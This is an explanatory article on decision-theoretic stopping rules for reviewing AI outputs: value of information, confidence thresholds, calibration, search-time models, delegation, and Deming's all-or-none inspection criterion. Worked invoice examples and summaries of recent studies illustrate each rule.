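# When to stop reviewing an automated system's outputs: value-of-information stopping rules

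## What a check of an automated system is worth

A value-of-information stopping rule, an idea from decision theory (the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty), determines when to stop gathering evidence and act. Suppose an AI system has entered 10,000 supplier invoices into a company's accounts. Some of the entries are wrong, but nobody knows how many, and each wrong entry that gets used costs the company $100. A reviewer can check an entry against the original document for $3 of working time, and we assume for now that she finds and corrects every error in the entries she checks. Checking all of them would cost $30,000 and would save $5,000 if 50 entries are wrong, or $100,000 if 1,000 are. She works through the entries from the top and has to decide when to stop.

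A check, or review, is one examination of one output, by a person or another system, at a cost. An escaped error is one that passes into use because nobody checked the output or because the checker missed it. If a check costs $3 and an escaped error costs $100, the break-even error rate is $3/$100, or 3%. At that rate, a perfect check saves as much as it costs on average. If the reviewer knew that the system got 1% of entries wrong, each check would save $1 on average, so she would check none of them. At 6%, each check would save $6, so she would check them all. But she doesn't know the rate, and she can only find it out by doing the checks she is trying to limit.

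Companies already face this choice with much messier numbers. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI tools. The company measured output in pull requests, which are packaged changes to the code that a colleague normally reads before they are merged. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the early-2025 baseline while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Reversals and follow-up fixes did not become more common, though He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects. The company may have dropped reviews that were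 not worth doing, or it may have let through errors that nobody has counted yet. Telling the two apart would require estimates of what a review and an error each cost the company. The study has neither, and it leaves open how to allocate scarce human attention across AI output.

### Correction and learning

A check of an invoice can pay for itself by fixing that invoice. Its correction value is the chance that the entry is wrong, times $100. Its learning value comes from the chance that the result will change how the reviewer treats the other 9,999 entries.

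The correction value of a check is the same for the last invoice in the pile as for the first, as long as the reviewer's estimate of the error rate doesn't change. Its learning value depends on how many outputs remain to which the reviewer can apply what the check shows, so checking the last invoice has no learning value. A check that finds no error corrects nothing, but it may still have been worth making if finding an error would have led the reviewer to check the whole pile.

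Reviewers have to decide when to stop at several scales. For a single output, a reviewer decides whether to examine it at all and, if so, for how long. For a batch, she decides how many outputs to sample before she trusts the rest. If the system keeps running, like an autopilot or an AI agent that works through the night, she decides how often to check it, because what she learned from earlier checks may no longer hold.

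### Putting a number on what a check can teach

To put a dollar value on what she could learn from checking, the reviewer must first state her prior, the probabilities she assigns before seeing any results. She then uses Bayes' theorem to update the prior with the results of the checks, which gives her posterior. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two error rates are possible, and that she gives a 70% chance to a rate of 1% and a 30% chance to a rate of 6%. The average is 2.5%, slightly below break-even. Without more information, her best choice is to trust the whole pile, at an expected loss of $25,000, compared with $30,000 for checking it all.

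Now imagine that someone could tell her the true rate before she chose. With a 70% chance she would hear "1%", trust the pile and lose $10,000. With a 30% chance she would hear "6%", check everything and spend $30,000. The average is $16,000, so knowing the rate improves her decision by $9,000. This is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI): how much better the decision would be, on average, if she knew the truth first. In general, let s stand for a possible state of the world, P(s) for its prior probability, and W(s, a) for the worth of taking action a when s is the true state. Then:

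EVPI = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ W(s, a) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · W(s, a)

The first term is the average value of taking the best action in each state. The second is the value of the single action that does best on average. The unknown in this formula is the error rate, so $9,000 is the value of knowing that rate. Knowing exactly which entries were wrong would be worth the full $25,000 if correcting them cost nothing.

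No sample can teach more than the truth, so EVPI is an upper limit on what any review can teach. For a particular, imperfect observation the matching quantity is the expected value of sample information (EVSI). The reviewer goes through the results z that she might see, works out her posterior and her best action for each one, averages over the results, and subtracts the worth of acting now:

EVSI = Σ_z P(z) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | z) · W(s, a) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) · W(s, a)

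For the first invoice the sum is short. The entry is wrong with a probability of 2.5%. If it is, the chance of the 6% rate jumps from 30% to 72%, the expected error rate rises to 4.6%, and she switches to checking the other 9,999, which saves $1.60 on each, or about $16,000. If the entry is correct she goes on trusting the pile, as she would have done anyway. The learning value of the check is therefore 2.5% of $16,000, about $400. Its correction value is $2.50. On correction alone a $3 check loses fifty cents, and the learning turns it into a bargain. (The two-rate prior flatters the result. A reviewer who spread her belief over many possible rates would usually move less on a single error.)

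Suppose she has now checked forty entries and all were correct. The chance that the error rate is 6% has fallen to about 5%, and the next check has a correction value of about $1.26. A wrong entry would raise the chance of the high rate only to 24%, and checking the rest is worthwhile only above 40%, so the forty-first check has no learning value on its own. A stopping rule determines, from the results so far, whether to check again or to stop and act. Under a rule that considered only the next check, she would have stopped by now. Whether she should stop is less clear, because a few errors among the next several checks could still change her mind.

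### An instrument for a failing machine

In these calculations, information has value only if it changes the action taken. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who worked on the supervision of automated systems, made the same point about aircraft equipment. His *Strategy for Optimum Acquisition of Information* (2006) considers whether to buy an instrument that reveals the true state of a system. The system is either working normally or in one of three degrees of failure. The operator, human or computer, has six possible actions, one suited to each state and two that suit none of the failures. In the table, the right response to a state is worth 0, and every other entry is the penalty for a wrong response. The figures are arbitrary, as Sheridan acknowledges. The last column gives each action's expected worth to an operator who knows only the probabilities, shown in brackets beside the states.

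| Action taken | System normal (0.93) | Worst failure (0.01) | Moderate failure (0.02) | Minor failure (0.04) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0 | −200 | −100 | −50 | **−6** |
| Response to worst failure | −40 | 0 | −20 | −40 | **−39.2** |
| Response to moderate failure | −20 | −50 | 0 | −30 | **−20.3** |
| Response to minor failure | −10 | −40 | −20 | 0 | **−10.1** |
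| Action A | −10 | −30 | −20 | −10 | **−10.4** |
| Action B | −5 | −20 | −10 | −5 | **−5.25** |

Each figure in the last column is a sum of probability times worth. For normal operation it is 0.93 × 0 + 0.01 × (−200) + 0.02 × (−100) + 0.04 × (−50) = −6. For action B it is 0.93 × (−5) + 0.01 × (−20) + 0.02 × (−10) + 0.04 × (−5) = −5.25, which makes B the best choice without an instrument, slightly better than normal operation. An operator with a perfect instrument would always choose the right response and score 0, an improvement of 0 − (−5.25) = 5.25. If the instrument costs C, its net value is 5.25 − C, so it is worth buying only if C is below 5.25.

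Most of the 5.25 comes from the 93% of cases in which the instrument shows that nothing is wrong and the operator can drop the hedge, action B. These cases contribute 4.65. Each of the three failures contributes only 0.2 after weighting by its probability, because B already protects fairly well against them and switching to the proper response gains little. If action B were unavailable, the best action without the instrument would be normal operation, and perfect knowledge would be worth 6, all of it from the failures. An instrument priced at 5.5 would therefore be worth buying only for an operator without action B. The value of checking a system depends on what the supervisor would have done without the check, and it is lower when the supervisor has a safe fallback that gives up little.

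The value of a check doesn't depend on how surprising its result is. This distinguishes information value from information in Claude Shannon's sense, which is measured in bits by how far a message reduces uncertainty. Sheridan (1995), in *Reflections on information and information value*, concludes that the two concepts are independent. For example, learning whether an invoice number is odd or even yields a full bit but is worth nothing to the reviewer. Learning whether an entry with a 2.5% chance of error is wrong yields only about 0.17 of a bit, but it is worth $2.50 in correction alone. Sheridan adds that the two are still related, because the cost of acquiring information is subtracted from its value, and the value can also shrink with the time it takes to acquire it.

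### Where the ideas came from

Stopping rules for inspection date from the Second World War, when the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University asked the mathematician Abraham Wald to analyse a quality control scheme. According to Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, Milton Friedman and Samuel Wilks first suggested the scheme. In Wald's version, an inspector draws items one at a time and after each one accepts the lot, rejects it or draws another. The work was kept secret until Wald (1945) published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, and a book followed in 1947. The inspector chooses in advance how often she is willing to accept a bad lot or reject a good one, but the test does not take into account the cost of an inspection or of a bad lot.

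Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer brought prices into the analysis at Harvard Business School. Schlaifer, a classical historian by training, had to teach statistics and decided that the standard authors had not addressed a businessman's main problem, which was what to do under uncertainty. Raiffa had taught Wald's theory at Columbia and was dissatisfied with it. In an interview with Fienberg (2008), *The Early Statistical Years*, he recalls that his idea of a typical problem was how much of a product to stock when demand is unknown. Their *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) lays out the decision as a tree with four moves: the decision maker chooses an experiment, chance supplies a result, the decision maker acts, and chance reveals the truth. One of the available experiments is the "null experiment", which means acting now. Stopping is therefore an option on the tree, and its expected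 worth can be compared with that of the other options. The comparison requires a forecast of one's own future posterior, which Schlaifer named the pre-posterior distribution.

Raiffa also gave up the classical idea that conclusions depend on when the reviewer planned to stop. Suppose nine invoices are correct and the tenth is wrong. One reviewer had planned to check exactly ten, and another had planned to continue until the first error. Classical tests give the two reviewers different answers because they take account of results that could have occurred but didn't. A Bayesian reaches the same posterior in both cases because the evidence is the same. A reviewer using a value-of-information rule can therefore look at the results after every check without adjusting for having looked, though not all advocates of statistical guarantees accept this.

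The textbook decision tree turned out to be too narrow for some business problems. In 1961–62 Raiffa advised on a thesis about oil wildcatters, who drill in unproven ground, and saw that an exploratory well was both a final action and a way of gathering information. The well might strike oil, and the driller also learned something about the field. Checking an invoice is similar when the reviewer corrects that invoice and also learns about the rest.

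Ronald Howard named the general idea in "Information Value Theory" (1966). Forty years later, Sheridan found that decision theorists knew the procedure well but that the people who spend money on information still hardly understood or applied it. Sheridan had already applied it to automation in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970), which used the pre-posterior method to work out how long someone in charge of an automatic process should wait between checks.

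## Checking a single output: whether to, and for how long

So far the reviewer has had no way to tell the invoices apart before checking them. Many automated systems, though, attach a confidence to each output, a probability that it is correct, and a reviewer can use these numbers to decide whether to check each one. If she already knows how far to trust the numbers, she learns nothing about the other outputs from one more check, so only its correction value counts.

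### The review threshold

Let p be the probability that an entry is correct, c the cost of checking it and L the loss if an error escapes. Reviewers make mistakes too, so let r be the probability that the entry is still wrong after the check. An unchecked entry costs (1 − p)L on average, and a checked one costs c + rL. Checking is the cheaper choice when

c + rL < (1 − p)L, which is the same as p < 1 − r − c/L.

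Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves this condition for systems that read invoices, bank statements and similar documents. The paper, by one independent author, is purely theoretical. For the invoice pile, with a perfect reviewer, a $3 check and a $100 loss, the threshold is a 97% chance that the entry is correct, which matches the 3% break-even error rate. If 1% of entries are still wrong after the check, the threshold falls to 96%. If an error would cost less than $3, the entry isn't worth checking even when it is certainly wrong.

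One system can need several thresholds. Suppose a wrong digit in a supplier's bank account number costs $5,000 and a wrong word in the description of the goods costs $5. With a perfect $3 check, the threshold is 99.94% for the account number and 40% for the description. A company that sent every field below 97% to a reviewer would check far too many descriptions and too few account numbers.

The meaning of r depends on how the reviewer works. If she ignores the system's entry and types her own from the document, r is her own error rate, regardless of the system's confidence. If she reads the system's entry and looks for mistakes, r depends on p. If she notices 80% of the errors, for example, a check saves 0.8 × (1 − p) × $100 on average, so it is worth its $3 cost only if p is below 96.25%. Either kind of reviewer may also make a correct entry wrong, and Lonkar wants companies to count those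 cases separately.

An earlier form of this threshold is the reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines. It lets a machine decline to classify a doubtful case. In a company, staff have to review the declined cases, and there may be more than they can handle. Lonkar therefore adds a cap on the share of documents that go to review. If every check takes equally long, a reviewer with too little time should start with the entries on which a check saves most. These aren't always the entries with the lowest confidence, so an account number at 99% can come before a description at 50%.

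### When the confidence is wrong

The threshold works only if p is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 99% of the outputs to which the system assigns 99% are correct. Suppose the invoice system assigns 99% to entries that are correct only 90% of the time. The reviewer passes them all and loses an average of $10 on each, which a $3 check would have prevented. If the system instead assigns 90% to entries that are correct 99% of the time, she spends $3 on each to save an average of $1. Overconfidence is the more dangerous mistake, because a needless check wastes at most $3, while skipping a needed check can cost up to $97.

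Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two classifiers that each sort four cases into positive and negative. Both get three cases right and wrongly label the same kind of case as positive, the first with a probability of 0.7 and the second with 0.8. If we add a rule that sends every case with a confidence below 0.75 to a person, it catches the first classifier's error but not the second's.

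A system's confidence can also be accurate but refer to the wrong thing. A system that reads documents may report how sure it is of each character. If it is right about each character 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads a ten-character amount correctly only 95% of the time, which is below the 97% threshold. It may also read every character correctly and then enter a debit as a credit. Lonkar argues that the confidence must refer to whatever the reviewer decides about, whether that is a field, a table or a whole document.

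A company can recalibrate a system by replacing each confidence score with the share of outputs at that score that were correct. To measure that share, someone has to check some of the high-confidence outputs that the threshold would let pass. These checks cost more than their correction value, but the company makes them for their learning value.

### Sending only some outputs to people

A supervisor who trusts the confidences can pass the sure cases and send the doubtful ones to people. She can also split a single judgement into parts and ask a person about only some of them. Researchers have tried this on peer review, with up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Language models assessed ten aspects of each paper, and a rule chose the aspects on which to add a human assessment. It favoured aspects that mattered a lot for the prediction and on which the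 human assessment was hard to guess from the AI's. With human assessments of three aspects, the predictions were as good as with all ten. But the human assessments came from existing reviews, so the result doesn't show how well people would judge three aspects if asked only about those.

The evidence from live participants is more informative. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid members of an online panel to classify statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, while participants could use any outside source. The experimenters knew which statements were true, so they could first calibrate the AI by sorting its raw scores into 200 bins and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its bin. In July 2024, 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability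 for each. This showed how often people were right at each level of AI confidence.

People beat the AI only when it was unsure. When the AI gave a statement a 50% probability of being true, participants classified 62% of such statements correctly. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied the AI's answer. Agarwal and colleagues measured r in the review threshold, whereas Lonkar assumes it. At an AI confidence of 69%, participants still got about 31% of statements wrong, so even a free check by one of them would have gained nothing.

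In September 2024 the experimenters tested five ways of dividing the work on a new group, who each judged 40 statements. Copying the AI on every statement would have been 73.3% accurate.

| Who classifies | What the person sees | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the average for the statements sent to people | 74.7% |
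| People, always | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, always | One of three levels (low, middling, high) | 72.5% |
| People, always | Only the share of true statements overall | 68.9% |

Selective routing was more accurate than either the AI or people alone, though it beat the AI by only 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements it was unsure about added almost nothing, presumably because its probability carries little information in those cases. The table leaves out the cost of people's time. When the AI's probability is 50%, a person adds 12 percentage points of accuracy, so sending her the statement is worthwhile only if her time costs less than 12% of the loss from a wrong classification.

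Agarwal and colleagues blame overconfidence for people's poor performance on the statements about which the AI was confident. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. They estimate that removing people's excess faith in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing their neglect of the AI's information would have raised it by 0.1. Participants also spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI was confident were true than on those it rated 50% likely to be true, but this had only a modest effect on the quality of their own information.

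These people were amateurs with a search engine, so the 69% figure won't apply to an accountant who has the original invoice. The figure also dates from 2024. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate how the results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, with web access. They ran no new experiment on people and assume that people would respond to a given probability as they did before. The new model classifies 86.4% of statements correctly. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5%, and would beat the AI alone by 0.4 points. Even that gain is doubtful, because when the researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors, the official answer was itself wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

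### How long to keep looking

A reviewer can compare an invoice entry with its document in a minute or two, and then the check is over. A long report or a block of code has no such natural end, so she has to choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats this as a search problem and borrows the mathematics from Bernard Koopman, who worked out a theory of search for the US Navy in 1946. Someone who looks steadily, with no idea where the hidden thing is, has the same chance of finding it in every minute in which she hasn't found it yet. If an error takes k minutes to find on average, the detection probability after V minutes is

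1 − exp(−V/k).

If an output contains an error and k = 5 minutes, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error in five minutes, 86% in ten, and 95% in fifteen.

It is convenient to count all the costs in minutes. Let q be the probability that the draft contains an error, R the time it takes to repair an error that she finds, and c′ the time that an escaped error costs later on, to her or to somebody else. Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters and that the reviewer fixes her checking time in advance. The expected total is then

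V + q · [(1 − exp(−V/k)) · R + exp(−V/k) · c′].

Another minute of looking costs one minute. It also has some chance of finding the error, and each find saves c′ − R. The chance is the probability that an error is present and still undetected, q · exp(−V/k), divided by k. She should stop when the saving has dropped to one minute per minute:

(q/k) · exp(−V/k) · (c′ − R) = 1

Solving for V gives

V = k ln(q/q₀), with q₀ = k/(c′ − R).

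Here q₀ is the error rate at which the first moment of checking breaks even. If q is lower, the reviewer shouldn't check at all. In Lijo's example, k = 5, R = 10 and c′ = 600 minutes, so an escaped error wastes ten hours. Then q₀ = 5/590, or 0.85%, and the reviewer should check a draft with a 10% chance of an error for 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes. The table applies the formula to several error rates.

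| Error rate of the system | Best checking time | Detection probability | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

Replacing a system that has a 30% error rate with one that has a 3% rate saves a company more than eleven minutes on every draft, but just as many errors escape (last column). This is because the reviewer stops when the chance that an undetected error remains falls to q₀, which depends only on how hard errors are to find and what they cost. With a better system, she starts closer to q₀ and reaches it sooner. Escaped errors become rarer only once the system's error rate drops below q₀ and she stops checking altogether.

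Making errors easier to find lowers the number that escape. If the system cites its sources and k drops from 5 minutes to 2.5, q₀ halves to 0.42%. The best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 for a draft with a 10% chance of an error. For a draft with a 1% chance, it rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because a check that was barely worth starting is now well worth the time. Lijo derives these results from the model and lists the prediction about better systems among those that nobody has tested yet.

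A real reviewer would probably stop once she found the error, and she would also learn from finding nothing. If the chance of an error starts at 10%, it falls to 3.9% after she finds nothing for five minutes. She should continue until it reaches 0.85%, which takes 12.8 minutes in total. The escape rate then varies slightly with the system's error rate. Lijo gives escape rates of 0.84%, 0.77% and 0.60% for systems that err 2%, 10% and 30% of the time, so better systems let slightly more errors through.

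### Too much trust and too little

All of this assumes the reviewer knows q. Suppose the true error rate is 10% and she believes it is 1%. She spends 0.8 minutes checking each draft instead of 12.3, saving 11.5 minutes. The share of drafts with an escaped error rises from 0.85% to 8.5%, which adds an average loss of 45 minutes per draft. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft, none of which appears in her own working time. In general, if she underestimates the error rate by a factor of m but still checks a little, the net loss per draft is k(m − 1 − ln m).

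Now suppose she errs by a factor of ten in the other direction and treats every draft as if it certainly contained an error. She looks for 11.5 minutes too long and prevents escaped errors worth 4.5 minutes, for a net loss of 7 minutes. The asymmetry comes from the shape of the detection curve. An over-trusting reviewer stops while looking is still productive, when one more minute would have saved ten. Each extra minute a distrustful reviewer spends is nearly useless, but it can waste at most a minute.

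Lijo proves that over-trust never lengthens the check and never reduces escaped errors, whatever the detection curve, but the exact formulas depend on the curve. Suppose a reviewer has to read for a while before she can recognise an error, so that her detection probability is 1 − exp(−(V/5)²), with the other numbers unchanged. Below an error rate of about 1.3% she should not check at all, and just above it she should check for more than five and a half minutes, because a shorter check would catch too few errors. The escape rate also changes, to about 0.3% for a system that errs 2% of the time and 0.2% for one that errs 10% of the time. The logarithmic rule also fails if some errors are obvious and others well hidden, because the curve then bends the other way, with quick finds at first and slow ones later.

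In a field experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen so that GPT-4 would handle it badly. Consultants without the AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with it took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. Lijo calculates that using the AI saved time overall only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 49 minutes. Lijo suggests that the consultants may have over-trusted the AI, but they may instead have trusted it no more than it deserved and had little at stake. Lijo admits that the published data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

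### An experiment on AI reviewers

To test parts of the model, Lijo ran an experiment in October 2026 in which one AI system checked another's drafts. Each draft was a one-page brief giving the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all, from reports filed after the models' training data were collected. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error left in a draft as 10 hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes, and was better than no check if the share of drafts with an error was above 27/600 minutes, or 4.5%.

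One part of the experiment fixed the number of lookups to trace the detection curve. With 0, 1, 3 and 9 lookups, the reviewer caught 0%, 32%, 48% and 100% of the planted errors. Lijo reads this as support for diminishing returns, and an exponential curve does fit slightly better than a straight line. But nearly all the bend comes from the first lookup, and each later one added eight or nine points on average. Each setting had only 25 drafts with an error. The reviewer also caught every error with nine lookups, whereas under Koopman's law some errors always remain.

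In another part, the reviewer chose its own effort after Lijo had told it the true error rate. It checked more as the rate rose, but 96% of the 120 reviews used either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, three reviews in four checked nothing. At 5%, 54% checked every line, and from 10% upward all of them did. The logarithmic rule would have had the reviewer check a few lines at low error rates, and a single lookup would indeed have been slightly better there than checking nothing or everything. At a 5% error rate, the average time lost is 30 minutes with no check, 27 with a full check and about 23 with a single lookup.

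The test of over-trust used 40 drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When Lijo gave the AI reviewer the true rate, it always checked, and no error escaped. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure escaped in 22.5% of the briefs. Under the time values set in the instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. The reviewer still corrected every wrong figure its lookups exposed, but it looked things up less often. Warning it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing.

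The 3% figure is below the 4.5% at which a full check breaks even under the reviewer's instructions, so a reviewer that believed it and did the sum would skip the check. That makes the result less dramatic than it sounds. Had Lijo told the reviewer 10%, an equally false figure, it would probably have checked every line, as it did whenever 10% was the true figure. The experiment shows what happens when an operator gives an obedient reviewer a wrong number, and is weaker evidence about whether AI reviewers tend to over-trust. It is a small preprint by one independent author, with a single reviewer model, planted errors and no human participants.

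The experiment was also meant to include natural errors, but the drafting system, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, made none in 140 briefs. A reviewer that knew nothing about the drafter checked every line of 20 of them and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having the larger model write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long. The 140 error-free briefs were enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below break-even, so an operator who had kept count could have dropped the review.

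### When the person who checks could do the work herself

In the search model, the reviewer always gets a draft, but many people who use AI at work can instead do the task by hand. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses between working by hand, delegating to the AI without checking, and delegating with some amount of checking. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Workers differ in how fast they work by hand and how well they spot errors, and each does what is best for herself, given what success, failure and effort are worth to her.

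Huang and colleagues prove that small differences between workers can lead to very different behaviour. In their numerical example, a worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. If her checking skill is α and her effort is s, on a scale from 0 to 1, she detects an AI error with probability 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), and the effort lowers her payoff by s. Doing the task by hand lowers a fast worker's payoff by 1. Such a worker does everything herself as long as α is below about 0.35. Just above 0.35, she delegates everything to the AI, checks with an effort of 0.75 and catches about 35% of its errors. Her success rate falls from 75% to 74%. Her employer cares more about success and less about her effort than she does, and with the values that Huang and colleagues assign, this small increase in her checking skill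 leaves the employer slightly worse off.

The jump comes from the choice between working by hand and delegating. As long as she delegates, the amount of checking changes smoothly with α. A slower worker, for whom doing the task by hand costs 2.5, always delegates and starts to check when α passes about 0.18. She catches 5.5% of the AI's errors at α = 0.2 and 40% at α = 0.5. Two such workers with α just below and just above 0.18 let through almost the same number of errors, even though only the second one checks.

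A better AI can also lower the success rate by leading a worker to delegate. If the fast worker has no skill at checking, she works by hand when the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, she does better for herself by delegating without a check, and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%. She judges the AI correctly, but she saves the effort while her employer bears most of the loss from the extra failures. If she also overestimates the AI, this happens under a wider range of conditions. Huang and colleagues find that the changes are less abrupt if delegating carries a penalty that rises with the share of work handed over, because some workers then delegate only part of it.

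Huang and colleagues have not tested the model, but they show how a company could estimate its parameters, using data from a radiologist who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI help. The radiologist matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI by itself matched them in 36.8%. With the AI, time per case fell by about a third. From these figures, Huang and colleagues infer that the radiologist detected only 9% of the AI's errors. The drop in accuracy is two cases out of 38, so it could easily be chance.

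## How many outputs to check before trusting the rest

A reviewer who has a confidence score for each output can use the scores to choose which ones to check. Many systems give no scores, or none she can trust, so the unchecked entries all look alike to her. For the invoice pile, she has to decide how many of the 10,000 to check before trusting the rest.

### Everything or nothing

Suppose first that she knows the error rate p, and that each entry is wrong with probability p regardless of the others. She checks n of the N entries at a cost of c each, and each escaped error costs L. Chernoff and Ray (1965), in *A Bayes Sequential Sampling Inspection Plan*, write the expected cost in a form equivalent to

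nc + (N − n)pL = NpL + n(c − pL).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on n, and the second is proportional to n. If p is below the break-even rate c/L, every check raises the expected cost, so the best n is 0. If p is above c/L, every check lowers the expected cost, so the best n is N. At an error rate of 2%, trusting all the outputs unchecked costs $20,000 on average, and 500 checks raise that to $20,500. Deciding after each result whether to continue doesn't help, because the expected cost then depends only on the expected number of checks.

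Quality engineers associate this result with the statistician W. Edwards Deming. His criterion, as Baudin (2017) gives it, compares the fraction of defective pieces with the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the fraction is below this ratio, the factory should inspect nothing, and otherwise it should inspect everything. Deming used the criterion to argue that factories waste money on acceptance sampling, in which they inspect a few pieces from each delivery to decide whether to accept all of it.

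The criterion was designed for parts that go into a larger product. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists its conditions: the analysis covers a single type of part, the factory tests every finished product before it leaves, a product fails that test if and only if the part is defective, and replacement parts are available. The loss from a defective part is then the cost of repairing the product, which the factory can look up. A wrong invoice entry may go unnoticed for months or forever, so the $100 in the example is harder to establish.

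The error rate must also be stable. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, says a process is in statistical control when its results vary only at random. He argues that without statistical control, a manufacturer can't rationally predict quality or cost. He adds that factories don't reach this state naturally and have to find and remove the special causes of trouble one by one. By this standard, a company that measured a 2% error rate last month can't rely on that figure if the vendor replaced the AI model yesterday.

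Emmanuel Papadakis, who supervised quality systems in manufacturing, requires a process to be stable before the criterion applies. Control charts must monitor the process continuously, and no batch made while it was out of control may reach the inspector. In the industrial cases Papadakis analysed, practice agreed with the criterion, and full inspection saved money where the criterion called for it. The aim was to improve each process until inspection could end, but in several cases the factories had to keep inspecting everything for a long time.

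The all-or-none result holds well beyond Deming's setting, for many kinds of inspection plan, as long as the outputs are independent with the same distribution of quality and the total cost is a sum of costs that arise in the same way for each output. It also holds when the reviewer makes mistakes, if these are independent too. Missed errors raise the break-even rate, as they do for a single output, but she should still check everything or nothing.

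Checking only part of a batch can be worthwhile when one of these conditions fails. For example, the cost of a check may not be the same for every output. Suppose the error rate is 6%, the reviewer has time for 2,000 checks at $3 each, and any further checks would have to go to an outside firm at $8 each. A check saves $6 on average, which is more than the reviewer's cost but less than the firm's, so the company should make exactly 2,000 checks.

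Errors aren't independent if a system can break down partway through a batch. In *An Optimal Lot-Sizing and Offline Inspection Policy* (2006), Anily and Grosfeld-Nir study a machine that has a constant chance of failing with each unit and stays broken until the batch ends. Similarly, an AI agent might get 99% of entries right until it loses track of the columns and 80% from then on, with a 1% chance of losing track at each entry. The error rate is 1.2% for the first entry and exceeds 3% from the twelfth onward. Passing the first eleven entries and checking the rest therefore costs less than checking them all and, in a long batch, far less than checking none. A check also gives information about later entries. If the first entry is wrong, there is an 82% chance that the agent was still on track for the second. If the first entry is correct, the chance is 98.2%, slightly below the 99% for the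 first entry because the agent has had another opportunity to fail.

In Anily and Grosfeld-Nir's problem, errors are a reason to stop inspecting. The manufacturer delivers only units that have passed inspection and scraps the rest, so once the machine has probably failed, the remaining units aren't worth inspecting. *Optimal Inspection Policy in Sequential Screening* likewise assumes that nobody uses an unchecked item. The invoice reviewer, however, has reason to keep checking when she finds errors, because the company will use whatever she leaves unchecked.

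The most common exception is an unknown error rate. Even if the system makes its mistakes independently, the outputs are not independent to the reviewer, because each error she finds makes her expect more. If costs are additive and the outputs are alike, this is the only reason to check some and then decide about the rest. The error rate may be uncertain because the system is new or because the rate varies between batches. *Bayesian Single Sampling Plans with Zero-Inflated Binomial Distribution Using Cost Optimization* (Sangeetha, Shalini and Hemalatha, 2025) recommends sampling plans with a prior when quality differs a lot between batches.

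### A prior for the invoice pile

The two-rate prior at the start of the example was convenient but crude. An unknown error rate is usually given a Beta distribution, which spreads belief over all rates between 0 and 1. Chernoff (1967), in *Sequential Models for Clinical Trials*, interprets Beta(*a*, *b*) as the knowledge gained from *a* + *b* imaginary earlier trials, *a* of which had the result being counted, which here is an error. A reviewer with a Beta(1, 49) prior therefore reasons as if she had already checked 50 entries and found one error.

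Her average error rate is 1/50, or 2%, and she gives a 22% chance to a rate above the 3% break-even. After n checks that reveal k errors, her average becomes

m = (1 + k)/(50 + n).

Without any checks, she would trust the pile and expect to lose $20,000. Knowing the true rate p would help her only if p were above 3%, when she would check everything and save $100p − $3 per entry. For this prior, the average of the excess over 3%, counting rates below 3% as zero, is

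E[max(p − 0.03, 0)] = 0.97⁵⁰/50 ≈ 0.00436.

Multiplying by $100 and 10,000 entries gives an EVPI of about $4,360 for the batch.

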